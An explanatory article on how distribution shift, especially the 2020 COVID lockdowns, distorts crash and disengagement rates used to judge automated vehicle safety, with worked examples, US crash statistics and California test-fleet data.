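# Distribution shift in driving data: how lockdowns, empty streets and other unusual conditions distort the measured safety of automated vehicles

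## How driving conditions enter a safety figure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which data were collected and the conditions in which people want to rely on them. For automated vehicles, it matters most for the safety record, because a crash rate comes from particular streets at particular hours, and the same car may do better or worse elsewhere. For example, the lockdowns of spring 2020 emptied the streets within weeks, so any crash rate from those months, for human drivers or for a test fleet, comes from traffic unlike that of an ordinary year.

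### The terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, including steering, braking, watching for other road users and planning manoeuvres. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for these systems. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules it adopted in April 2026, limits the term to Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, and so excludes ordinary driver assistance.

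The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed an ADS for, including road types, speeds, hours and weather. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe the mid-2024 ODD of their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo. It included nearly all non-motorway roads with speed limits up to 50 mph and excluded fog, rain and blowing sand above certain thresholds. Because an ODD only sets limits, two fleets with identical ODDs can drive in very different mixes of conditions.

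Exposure is the amount of driving over which one counts events, usually measured in vehicle miles travelled (VMT). For robotaxi services, the usual measure is rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo had driven 271.3 million of these by the end of June 2026. The event rate is the number of events divided by exposure. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about three crashes over 7.14 million miles. Their human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers, was 2.80 per million miles.

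A disengagement is a handover from the system to the test driver during a road test. For years, companies testing in California had to report disengagements annually. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that these reports are not suitable for comparing companies. The old rule covered every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped the requirement because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies now report, including system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and vehicle miles travelled. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that because developers choose their own vehicles, routes and testing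 strategies, a disengagement rate reflects those choices as well as the quality of the system.

Crash counts without any measure of exposure mislead more crudely. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of ADS crashes under its Standing General Order, but the data contain no mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses these data to count 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco and 74 in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. The counts are little help in judging which city is harder for the cars, because Waymo drives far more in San Francisco. Up to March 2026, it had driven 67.1 million rider-only miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 15.8 million in Austin. The mileage has to come from the operator, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues see open methods and independent replication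 as the only way around this, since an outsider without the mileage cannot calculate a crash rate.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses a partial substitute called quasi-induced exposure. This method uses the number of crashes in which another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle as a proxy for how much the ADS vehicle drove, and compares it with the number in which the ADS vehicle did the striking. In rear-end crashes, the ratio of striking to struck is one to one among human drivers. For ADS vehicles it was 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Both kinds of crash come from the same streets and hours, so a quiet month should lower them together, which is an advantage over a rate per mile. However, the method assumes that cars get struck in proportion to how much they drive. An ADS that braked abruptly would be struck from behind more often, which would lower the ratio and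 make the ADS look safer than it is. The paper found no sign of this in how often the ADS vehicle was stationary at impact (52% of rear-end crashes, against 65% for human-driven vehicles), though that is an indirect check.

### The overall rate as a sum

Miles differ, and a single rate conceals it. Divide all driving into situations, by place, hour, traffic or anything else that affects risk. Write p for the share of miles in a situation and r for the event rate there. The overall rate R is then

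R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

where the shares add up to 1. This is plain bookkeeping and holds for any fleet and any division into situations. Chen and colleagues build human crash rates in this way, dividing crashes by miles within each slice of driving and weighting the slices by mileage. Testing by simulated scenario needs the same ingredients. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) requires an estimate of exposure for every type of scenario, either as occurrences per hour or as a share of driving time, since a failure matters more in a situation that vehicles meet daily than in one they meet once in ten years.

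Both factors vary a good deal. In San Francisco in 2016, according to figures from Chen and colleagues, the rate of police-reported crashes was 0.66 times the city's average between 6 and 9 a.m. and 1.25 times the average between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m. Human drivers drove 24.1% of their miles in those evening and night hours, compared with 40.5% for Waymo's driverless cars up to mid-2024.

Suppose an ADS has 1 contact (any touch with another road user or an object) per 100,000 miles on quiet streets and 6 on busy ones. In ordinary service, 60% of its miles are busy, so its overall rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.0 contacts per 100,000 miles. If the city then empties and busy miles fall to 15% of the total, the rate drops to 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.75, a 56% decrease with no change to the software.

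More driving on the emptied streets would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. Ten million miles would yield about 175 contacts, and the usual 95% interval would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.0 per 100,000 miles. This interval allows only for chance in the count of contacts, and the rate in ordinary service, 4.0, lies far outside it.

### Three kinds of shift

In the example, only the shares of busy and quiet miles changed. This is a **change of mix**, or covariate shift: the same situations occur with different frequencies, while the risk within each stays the same. An analyst can correct for it by reweighting, which means counting each observation more or less until the data match the mix of the target conditions. Here each busy mile counts four times (0.60 divided by 0.15) and each quiet mile a little under half, which brings the sum back to 4.0. To do this, the analyst needs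 a record of which miles were busy and must know the share of busy miles in ordinary service. A change of mix can also be detected before any crash, because logs show where and when the cars drove, and a two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, can detect the difference.

A **change of behaviour**, or concept shift, changes the contact rates themselves. If other drivers speed on the emptied streets and contacts on quiet streets double to 2 per 100,000 miles, the recorded rate becomes 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 6 = 2.6. Reweighting restores the ordinary shares of quiet and busy streets but keeps the lockdown rates, so it gives 4.4 instead of the 4.0 of ordinary service. That error is small and overstates the risk, but the error can also be large and understate it. If quiet streets kept their old rate and the remaining traffic on busy streets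 were so sparse that contacts there halved to 3, the same correction would give 2.2, little more than half the true figure. Avoiding such errors requires data from the conditions of interest or a separate estimate of how much each rate changed. A new software release creates the same problem, because it changes the rates of the ADS even though the streets stay the same.

Which of these two kinds of shift a change counts as depends on how finely the analyst divides the driving. Speeding changes the risk on a "quiet street", but if the analyst splits quiet streets by the speed of the surrounding traffic, the same speeding becomes a change of mix, and reweighting works again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own slices may contain factors they did not measure, and that coarse slices tend to bring a corrected rate closer to the uncorrected one. Finer slices may reduce this effect, but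 each holds fewer miles and fewer crashes, and some hold none.

The remaining case is a **lack of overlap**, where a situation that matters in the target conditions does not occur in the data. Suppose the ADS drove no busy miles at all. Its record shows a rate of 1.0, and its rate in ordinary service is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × r, where r is the unknown rate on busy miles. If r is 6, the result is 4.0, and if r is 20, it is 12.4. The record gives no evidence for choosing between these values. Reweighting fails because no weight can turn zero observations into 60% of the total. The missing rate must come from new driving, simulation or an assumption.

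Having very few busy-street miles is almost as bad as having none, and much easier to overlook. If 1,000 miles in 100,000 were busy, the expected number of busy-street contacts would be 0.06, and the chance of seeing none would be about 94%. The analyst would then most likely enter a busy-street rate of zero and give it a weight of 60%. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as the reweighted data.

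Human driving data can also have gaps. Chen and colleagues had to drop map cells with no human mileage, but these held only about 0.01% of Waymo's rider-only miles, too few to matter. Severe weather is harder to dismiss, because they found no data on how much people drive in it and so could not adjust for it.

### Two records in one comparison

A claim that an ADS is safer than human drivers compares two rates, and shift can distort either the ADS record or the human benchmark. Suppose human drivers in the same invented city have 2 contacts per 100,000 miles on quiet streets and 8 on busy ones. The ADS has 1 and 6, so it is better on both, but a comparison of overall rates still depends on where each side drove.

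| Busy share of ADS miles | Busy share of human miles | ADS rate | Human rate | ADS compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 4.0 | 5.6 | 29% lower |
| 15% | 60% | 1.75 | 5.6 | 69% lower |
| 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 38% higher |
| 15% | 15% | 1.75 | 2.9 | 40% lower |
| 15% | 80% | 1.75 | 6.8 | 74% lower |

The ADS's true advantage in ordinary service is 29%. Comparing an ADS record from emptied streets with an ordinary human benchmark more than doubles the apparent advantage. The reverse comparison, with an ordinary ADS record and a human benchmark from emptied streets, makes the ADS look more dangerous than people even though it is safer on every street. When both records come from emptied streets, the errors mostly cancel. They would cancel exactly only if the ADS had the same advantage everywhere, but its rate is half the human rate on quiet streets and three quarters of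 it on busy ones. In the bottom row the errors add up, because the ADS drove quiet streets while the benchmark comes from a district busier than the city as a whole.

Human crash benchmarks are sometimes too high, which makes any ADS look good by comparison. Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, compared its first million miles with more than 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco, for which researchers had estimated one crash per 15,414 miles. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, object that the researchers were highly confident in a crash rate for a small area of the city but used a different, higher rate for the whole city.

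Waymo (2023) wrote that a meaningful comparison between automated systems has to account for road types, traffic and pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation. But Waymo describes its public comparison with people only as a comparison with drivers at the average benchmark rate who cover the same distance in the areas where it operates. This description does not specify the time of day, and in San Francisco the two groups' driving hours differed widely.

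### Training data and test data

The miles in all these cases are test data, which people use to judge a system. An ADS that learns from examples also has training data, and it may drive worse on streets that differ from that data. A difference between the streets and the test data does not change how the car drives, but it leads people to misjudge how safe the car is.

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, show on a small scale how a shift can impair the driving itself. They trained a neural network to steer in a driving simulator, then brightened the images by adding a fixed amount to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. With 80 added, the network could barely follow the correct steering, and with 120 it could not steer. They acknowledge that this is a toy example, and a modern ADS relies on far more than one camera. Keser, Orhan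 and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish covariate shift, which covers changes in light and weather, from semantic shift, in which kinds of objects appear that were absent from the training images. They use covariate shift to mean a departure from what a network has learned, whereas in crash statistics the term refers to a change in the mix of miles behind a rate.

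The distinction matters most when the training data and the test data have the same gap. Suppose developers train the invented ADS mainly on emptied streets, so it has 12 contacts per 100,000 busy miles where a better-trained system would have 6, and then test it on the same emptied streets. Its measured rate is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 12 = 2.65 contacts per 100,000 miles. That looks better than the better-trained system's 4.0 in ordinary service, but the invented ADS's true rate in ordinary service is 7.6. Reweighting could recover that figure if the test included enough busy miles, but the car would still have 12 contacts per 100,000 busy miles until its engineers trained it on busy streets.

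## The 2020 lockdown in the human crash record

The human benchmark can also come from unusual conditions, and 2020 is the clearest American example. Driving followed its usual pattern in January and February, fell from March to a low in April, and was below the 2019 level from June onwards. According to NHTSA, Americans drove 11% fewer miles in 2020 than in 2019, police reported an estimated 22% fewer crashes, and 17% fewer people were injured. But fatal crashes rose by 6.8%, and deaths per 100 million miles rose from 1.11 to 1.34, the highest rate since 2007.

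### Crash rates by severity

Stewart (2022), in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Crashes in 2020*, gives the counts from which to calculate rates per mile. In 2019 there were 2.07 police-reported crashes per million miles, and in 2020 there were 1.81, a fall of about 13%. Over the same period the rate of fatal crashes rose by 20%. (NHTSA puts the rise in the death rate at 21% because it compares the rounded rates, 1.34 and 1.11. The unrounded counts give 20%.)

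The last column of the table compares a hypothetical ADS, whose crash rate at every severity is 60% of the human rate in 2019, with human drivers in 2020.

| Severity | Crashes in 2019 | Crashes in 2020 | Change in number | Change per mile | ADS rate as a share of the 2020 human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 4,806,253 | 3,621,681 | −25% | −15% | 71% |
| Injury | 1,916,344 | 1,593,390 | −17% | −7% | 64% |
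| Fatal | 33,487 | 35,766 | +7% | +20% | 50% |
| All | 6,756,084 | 5,250,837 | −22% | −13% | 69% |

The ADS drives as before, but its measured advantage over human drivers shrinks from 40% to 31% for all crashes and grows to 50% for fatal crashes. No single correction factor for 2020 can fix both comparisons. The error in the all-crash comparison will affect young fleets more often, because human drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and a fleet with a few million miles has too few fatal crashes to compare.

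The same pattern held for pedestrians, with 28% fewer injured and 3.9% more killed in 2020. Among all police-reported crashes, about one in 202 was fatal in 2019 and one in 147 in 2020. The fatal crash counts are more reliable because NHTSA records every fatal crash but estimates nonfatal crashes from a sample of police reports.

Older estimates for 2020 still circulate. NHTSA's *2020 Fatality Data Show Increased Traffic Fatalities During Pandemic* estimated 38,680 deaths, a 13.2% fall in mileage and a rate of 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles. The death estimate was within half a percent of Stewart's count of 38,824. The mileage estimate was further off, which accounts for the difference in the rate. Dividing the early death estimate by the later mileage gives 1.33. Combining the early mileage with the later crash counts gives a 10.5% fall in crashes per mile instead of 12.7%.

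The early estimates also got the urban-rural split of the increase in deaths wrong. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2021) put the rise at 7% on both urban and rural roads, whereas Stewart reports 8.5% on urban roads and 2.3% on rural ones. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2021* later revised Stewart's total for 2020 slightly, to 39,007 deaths, though the rate still rounds to 1.34.

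### The proposed causes

Stewart attributes the additional deaths largely to speeding, alcohol and unbelted driving. Deaths in speeding-related crashes rose by 1,666, deaths in crashes with a driver over the alcohol limit by 1,458, and deaths of unbelted occupants by 1,370. These increases add up to 4,494, more than the overall rise of 2,469, because many deaths are counted in more than one group.

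The three behaviours explain the rise in the number of deaths better than the rise in deaths per mile. At the 2019 death rate, the miles driven in 2020 would have led to about 32,400 deaths, so the excess was closer to 6,500 than to the 2,469 increase in the count. Speeding-related deaths make up two thirds of that increase but only about 42% of the larger excess. Excluding them, deaths per mile still rose by 16%. Some of that rise may be due to speeding that officers did not record.

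The evidence is strongest for **speeding**. In April 2020 total deaths were 18% lower than a year earlier, but speeding-related deaths were 2% higher, and in July they were 39% higher. That classification depends on a charge or a police officer's judgement, but NHTSA's *Continuation of Research on Traffic Safety During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) reports that measured average speeds also rose in the last three quarters of 2020 and that driving at 20 mph or more above the limit became more common. On the larger local roads in cities, even the slowest 1% of vehicles went faster from March onwards. One company that tracks drivers by phone found that trips fell by half while its measure of speeding risk rose by 45%, though NHTSA calls the data and methods of such companies opaque.

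Speed could also explain the opposite changes in the table. Vehicles on empty roads have fewer others to hit, but crashes at higher speeds do more harm. Deaths in single-vehicle crashes rose by 9.4%, compared with 3.7% in crashes involving several vehicles.

The evidence on alcohol and drugs is more mixed. Alcohol-related deaths per mile rose by 28%, but the share of drivers in fatal crashes who were over the limit rose only from 19% to 20%, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2020*. Sober drivers must therefore have had more fatal crashes per mile as well. NHTSA's *2019 Fatality Data Show Continued Annual Decline in Traffic Deaths* describes a study at five trauma centres that tested seriously or fatally injured road users between mid-March and mid-July 2020. Almost two thirds of the drivers tested positive for alcohol or another active drug, and the number positive for opioids had nearly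 doubled from the previous six months. Because the sample contains no uninjured drivers, it cannot show whether drug use became more dangerous or more common among everyone on the road. A positive test also does not prove that the drug caused the crash.

Deaths of **unbelted occupants** rose by 14% in 2020 and deaths of belted occupants fell by 3.7%, yet observers found 90.3% of adults in front seats wearing belts, statistically no different from 90.7% in 2019. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2021* (2021) puts the next year's figure at 90.4%. The observers may have missed some of the change because they work in daylight, while unbelted deaths rose by 18% at night and by 10% during the day. The few people who never wore belts may also have driven more, or faster. Lower belt use cannot explain the whole rise in deaths per mile, because deaths of belted occupants fell by less than mileage did and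 so rose by 8% per mile. Belt use also complicates benchmarks, because a missing belt can turn an injury crash into a fatal one without any change in how anybody drives.

The mix of people on the road changed. Older people largely stayed at home, and the number of drivers aged 65 and over in fatal crashes fell by 9.8%, while deaths among people aged 25 to 34 rose by 17%. *Traffic Safety During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (Wagner, 2021) notes that passenger vehicles covered fewer miles than in 2019 and trucks covered more. The additional truck traffic probably did not cause the rise in deaths, since deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell by 1.3%. Motorcycles and similar vehicles are a more likely cause. *Using a Safe System Framework to Examine the Roadway Mortality Increase Pre-COVID-19* traces almost half of the excess deaths in New York State during the pandemic to motorised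 two-wheelers. Nationally, motorcyclists account for 535 of the 2,469 additional deaths.

The last proposed explanation, **fewer reports to police**, concerns minor crashes. If officers attended fewer of them, or more drivers exchanged details and left, the recorded rate would drop without any gain in safety. Damage-only crashes did fall most, which is consistent with underreporting but also with thinner traffic. Underreporting could explain the entire fall in the overall crash rate only if about one in eight crashes that would have been recorded in 2019 went unrecorded in 2020. Wagner lists changed enforcement among the year's conditions, and NHTSA relaxed its requirements on states for enforcement campaigns, but neither shows how many crashes went unreported.

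Ambulance records provide a partial check because they do not depend on police reports. The share of crash patients with a 36.1% or lower chance of survival rose from 1.00% in 2019 to 1.21% in 2020. This supports a real shift towards severe injury, although the share would also rise if people with slight injuries avoided ambulances during the epidemic. Either way, missing reports of minor crashes cannot explain the rise in fatal crashes.

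### Separating mix from behaviour

How much of the rise in deaths came from a change of mix? For urban and rural roads one can do the sum. In 2019 there were 0.88 deaths per 100 million urban miles and 1.66 per 100 million rural miles, and about 30% of miles were rural. Urban driving then fell by 12% and rural driving by 8.2%, which raised the rural share to about 31%. With the 2019 rates and the 2020 shares, the overall rate would be

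0.69 × 0.88 + 0.31 × 1.66 = 1.12

compared with 1.11 in 2019 and an actual 1.34 in 2020. The move towards more dangerous rural roads therefore explains very little. Almost all of the rise occurred within the two categories, where the rate went up by 23% on urban roads and 11% on rural ones. An analyst who reweighted the 2020 record back to the ordinary split of town and country would barely change it.

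Dividing the driving into finer categories might show that more of this increase came from a change in mix. The obvious split is between day and night, because 2,156 of the 2,469 additional deaths occurred between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. But Stewart gives no mileage by hour, so the same calculation can't be done here.

The raw death counts still limit how much a change in the mix of driving can explain. If the death rate per mile in each situation stays the same, deaths can rise only where people drive more miles in absolute terms, not just a larger share of a smaller total. Night deaths rose by 12%, so either Americans drove about 12% more miles at night in a year of lockdowns, or a night-time mile became more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the 17% rise in deaths among people aged 25 to 34. Miles could conceivably have risen for motorcycles, or on some streets late at night, but this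 is a strained explanation for the whole country. A change in mix fits April 2020 better, when deaths fell along with traffic.

It is harder to establish whether individual drivers changed their habits. NHTSA writes that those who remained on the roads took more risks, which could mean that they became more reckless or that cautious people had stayed at home. In a survey that NHTSA cites, 7.6% of American respondents said they were more likely to speed excessively than before the pandemic. This is direct evidence that some drivers changed their behaviour, though it is self-reported and comes from a small minority. The difference between the two explanations affects any forecast, because a change in who drives should reverse when the others return, whereas new habits may persist.

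### Crashes in New York, Los Angeles and Boston

National totals also don't show where crashes happened within a city, which matters for fleets that serve only a few districts. Karadla (2021), in *Analyzing Effects of The COVID-19 Pandemic on Road Traffic Safety*, compared crash locations in New York, Los Angeles and Boston over 30-day periods from 2018 to 2021. The method, kernel density estimation, spreads each crash over its surroundings to produce a smooth map with peaks, or hot spots. In New York the hot spots moved from Midtown and Lower Manhattan to the Upper East Side, the West Bronx and southern Brooklyn. In Los Angeles they moved from Hollywood and the north of the city to the south, and in Boston from the South End and South Boston to Dorchester. Karadla describes a statistical test for such moves but reports no results from it.

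Lin, Shi and Li (2021), in *Assessing inequality, irregularity, and severity regarding road traffic safety during COVID-19*, did report results, for Los Angeles and New York. They first looked for the date on which travel changed abruptly, using Google's index of people's movements, and found 15 March 2020, several days before the stay-at-home orders. They then compared crash locations in the 30 days before and after that date with each other and with the same weeks of 2019. Their two-sample test starts from two density maps, f₁ and f₂, and adds up the squared difference between them over the whole city:

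ISE = ∫ (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² dx

A large value suggests that the crashes did not come from the same spatial pattern. The lockdown map differed from each of the other three in both cities, with p-values between 0.002 and 0.009 in Los Angeles and below 0.001 in New York. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the underlying pattern had stayed the same.) The two maps from 2019 did not differ significantly in either city, with p-values of 0.44 and 0.11, so an ordinary seasonal shift is an unlikely explanation.

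Before the crash hot spots in Los Angeles shifted, the worst had up to 80 crashes a month. Afterwards, the new hot spots in the south had more than 110, although crashes in the city as a whole had fallen. Crash times also changed. In New York, the shares of crashes at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. fell, and the share at 7 p.m. rose.

These tests detect a shift in where crashes happen, which can occur simply because people drive in different places. Neither study has mileage by district, so neither can separate busier streets from more dangerous ones. Lin, Shi and Li note that the hot spots moved from richer to poorer areas and suggest that poorer residents were less able to work from home. If so, much of the shift came from a change in how driving was distributed across districts.

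Their result on severity appears to contradict the national one. In New York the share of crashes without injury rose after 15 March, and they conclude that crashes became less severe. But the number of fatal crashes did not change significantly while traffic fell sharply, which is compatible with a higher rate of fatal crashes per mile. The shift towards less severe crashes was already reversing after 60 days, and a few weeks in one city contain too few fatal crashes for a firm conclusion.

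The overall crash rate also didn't move in the same direction everywhere. *A Descriptive Analysis on the Impact of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Road Traffic* collects early studies from several countries. In the Spanish province of Tarragona, crashes fell by 74.3% and mobility by 62.9%, so the number of crashes relative to travel fell. In one Greek study, traffic fell by 57% but crashes by only 42%, so the number of crashes relative to travel rose. A correction estimated in one place could therefore adjust the crash rate in the wrong direction in another.

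### Persistence and the choice of baseline

Americans drove 3.14 trillion miles in 2021, about 96% of the 2019 total. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2021* reports 42,939 deaths and an estimated 6.10 million crashes for that year. Deaths per mile were 23% above the 2019 level, slightly higher than in 2020. Crashes per mile were still 6% below the 2019 level, after reversing about half of their 2020 fall.

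Fast driving continued as traffic returned in 2021, which is the best evidence that empty streets were not the sole cause of the deaths. NHTSA found that the fastest 1% of vehicles on urban interstates were consistently faster from March to June 2021, and concluded that low traffic might not completely explain the change in behaviour. In the ambulance data, the share of patients who were severely injured was 1.17% in the first 34 weeks of 2021, close to the 2020 figure. However, travel had not fully returned to normal. About 23% of people stayed at home on a given day in May and June 2021, compared with 19% before the pandemic.

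NHTSA waived or postponed the states' annual seat-belt surveys in 2020, along with several other duties, because the health emergency had substantially affected them. But it kept 2020 in its crash series and used it as the last year of its ten-year comparisons, where one abnormal year can alter a trend. Between 2010 and 2019, the number of drivers aged 65 and over in fatal crashes rose by 37%, the most of any age group. Between 2011 and 2020, it rose by 26%, less than the 33% increase for drivers aged 25 to 44. Stewart warns that these changes in trend are probably temporary, but leaves the figures unadjusted.

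Anyone choosing a human benchmark must also decide which years to use. Pooling 2019, 2020 and 2021 reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The ADS with 60% of the 2019 human crash rate would have 64% of the pooled rate for all crashes and, if its death rate is also 60% of the 2019 human rate, 53% of the pooled rate for deaths. Using 2019 alone better represents ordinary traffic before the pandemic, but it is a poor match for an ADS that drove in 2021 among people who were still speeding. Human drivers from 2021 are a fairer comparison for those miles.

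Comparing human and ADS crash rates from the same year is sensible for 2020 too, including for the autonomous test vehicles that had collisions in California that year, provided the human record comes from the same streets. The errors still do not cancel exactly. Drunk and speeding drivers endanger an ADS as they endanger everyone else, but the human rate also includes the deterioration in the drivers being measured.

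## California's autonomous test fleets during the lockdown

California's test fleets barely drove in the weeks when the streets were emptiest. The state ordered people to stay at home in mid-March 2020. It regarded companies developing automated vehicles as non-essential businesses, as Tan (2022) explains in *Pandemic effects to autonomous vehicles test operations in California*. Distancing rules also prevented test cars from carrying their usual two operators. According to MIT Technology Review, Embark, a developer of self-driving trucks, grounded almost all of its 13 vehicles, and Cruise left most of its 200 in the garage.

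### The halt and the return

The companies turned to simulation and to recordings they already had. Embark built a tool that its truck drivers used to annotate four years of driving data, judging whether a scene was noteworthy and how they would have handled it. At Aurora, vehicle operators searched old recordings for events that engineers could turn into virtual tests. Scale AI, which labels data for several of these companies, marked every point in old three-dimensional scans as part of a pedestrian, stop sign, shrub or other object. This work reused data from miles already driven in ordinary traffic, so it could improve the software but added nothing to the record of how the vehicles performed on the road.

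Simulated driving also differs from real driving. Vanian (2020), in *Self-driving cars are returning to work too*, quotes Sameer Qureshi, a director of Lyft's self-driving programme, on how worn brakes change the way a real car stops, an effect that simulators have trouble reproducing. Lyft planned to compare its simulated results with real driving once its cars were back on the road.

Waymo resumed testing in Phoenix on 11 May. VentureBeat reported that Aurora and Baidu had also resumed work in California by then, while Cruise, Lyft, Uber and Argo AI would not give a date for their return. Lyft announced around the start of July that it was resuming tests after three months, but only on a test track in Palo Alto. Cruise and Pony.ai had meanwhile used some of their cars to deliver food, probably on different routes from their usual tests.

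Tan groups the 22 companies with test records in both years by what they did after the halt. Eight, including Waymo and Cruise, resumed testing at a lower level than before. Three, including Zoox, drove more than in the same months of 2019. Eight moved above and below their 2019 mileage from month to month, and three did not resume testing that year. (Tan counts nine companies in the first group but names eight, which is the number needed for the groups to total 22.) Tan puts Pony.ai in the first group although its yearly mileage rose, which is possible only if it drove far more than usual before the lockdown.

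### The missing miles

Tan's figures come from the companies' annual reports to the California DMV, which run from December to November. "2020" therefore begins in December 2019.

| Company | Million miles, 2019 | Million miles, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.454 | 0.629 | −57% |
| Cruise | 0.831 | 0.770 | −7% |
| Pony.ai | 0.175 | 0.225 | +29% |
| Zoox | 0.067 | 0.103 | +54% |
| Nuro | 0.069 | 0.055 | −20% |
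| 17 others | 0.154 | 0.172 | +12% |
| All 22 | 2.750 | 1.955 | −29% |

The sample covers nearly all testing in the state. Permit holders reported a total of 2.88 million miles in 2019 (California DMV, 2020) and nearly 2 million in 2020 (CollisionWeek, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California*, 2021).

Waymo accounts for the whole decline. It drove 825,000 fewer miles than the year before, while the total fell by 795,000 and the other 21 companies together drove 2% more. Waymo's share of the miles fell from 53% to 32%, so any statewide figure for 2020 describes a different mix of cars than in 2019. The table does not show how much Waymo's total driving fell, because companies did not have to report testing outside California, on private tracks or in simulation.

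Tan also tested for a trend in mileage by comparing each month only with the same month in other years. Mileage clearly rose from December 2014 to November 2019. Over the last two reporting years, Tan found no significant trend (p = 0.149) and concludes that the pandemic ended the growth. That is very likely true, but the second test used only 12 pairs of months. Its correlation of −0.5 means that mileage was lower than a year earlier in nine months and higher in three. Since Tan dates the drop from March to November, the three higher months must be December, January and February.

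The annual figures for 2020 thus combine three busy months before the lockdown, a near-halt in spring and a partial recovery. The fleets collected little data in spring, and the data they collected after restarting came from traffic that was still thinner than normal, though no longer at its April low. The missing data does less harm than this unusual data because it only makes a safety figure less precise. But it also means that these records contain very little evidence of how an ADS copes with streets as empty as those of April 2020.

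### Disengagement rates in 2019 and 2020

The DMV reports also include disengagement counts. The 2019 counts below come from The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*, and the 2020 counts come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

| Company and year | Miles | Disengagements | Per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
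| Waymo, 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 7.6 |
| Waymo, 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 3.3 |
| Cruise, 2019 | 831,039 | 68 | 8.2 |
| Cruise, 2020 | 770,049 | 27 | 3.5 |

Waymo's rate fell by 56% (95% interval 30% to 72%) and Cruise's by 57% (33% to 73%), so chance is a poor explanation for either fall. The rate in the invented city, where only the traffic changed, also fell by 56%, but the match with Waymo's figure is a coincidence.

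Several things changed together between the two years, and as a rough model one can multiply their effects:

2020 rate ÷ 2019 rate = software × traffic × place × operators

For Waymo, the left side is 0.44. If thinner traffic had cut the rate by 30% (a factor of 0.7), the other three factors together would have cut it by a further 37% (a factor of 0.63). If traffic had cut it by 56%, the other three would have had no net effect. The annual reports give only the left side, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from the software.

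Lighter traffic probably affected the 2020 disengagement figures. When they appeared, Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, pointed out that driving in a city with less traffic during a pandemic may lead to longer runs without intervention. Detroit News' *Cruise Posted Most California AV Testing Miles in 2020* (2021) includes his remark and reports that Cruise attributed most of its disengagements to handling other road users who were behaving poorly. Such encounters should be rarer on emptier streets. The link to traffic is weaker for Waymo. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) classes 61 of Waymo's 110 disengagements in 2019 as perception problems, a group that includes wrong predictions of what other road users would do but also bad weather. Fenwick, a law firm, objects in *Autonomous Vehicle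 Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off* that the disengagement measure rewards companies for testing in easier conditions. In 2020, lighter traffic could have improved a company's results even if it hadn't chosen easier routes.

About two thirds of the drop in Cruise's annual disengagement rate from 2019 to 2020 had already happened by late 2019, before any lockdown. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives 43 disengagements over 328,285 miles in the first half of 2019 and 25 over 502,755 miles in the second, a fall from 13.1 to 5.0 per 100,000 miles. VentureBeat attributes the fall partly to revamped testing procedures. The 2020 rate was 29% lower than the rate for the second half of 2019, with an interval from 59% lower to 21% higher, so there may have been no further improvement for the lockdown to explain.

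Cruise also wrote that it had averaged more than 60,000 miles between disengagements in the second half of 2020 and had none in the last three months of the year. If empty streets had been the main cause of the low rate, results would probably have been best in spring and worsened as traffic returned. The later improvement is therefore evidence for better software or different procedures over lighter traffic, but weak evidence, because Cruise drove so little in spring.

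Of the 21 companies for which Crowe lists both years, 15 drove further between disengagements in 2020. A common cause such as thin traffic could explain this, but so, equally well, could a young technology that was improving everywhere. Zoox's mileage rose by half, but its miles per disengagement hardly changed, from 1,596 in 2019 to 1,627 in 2020.

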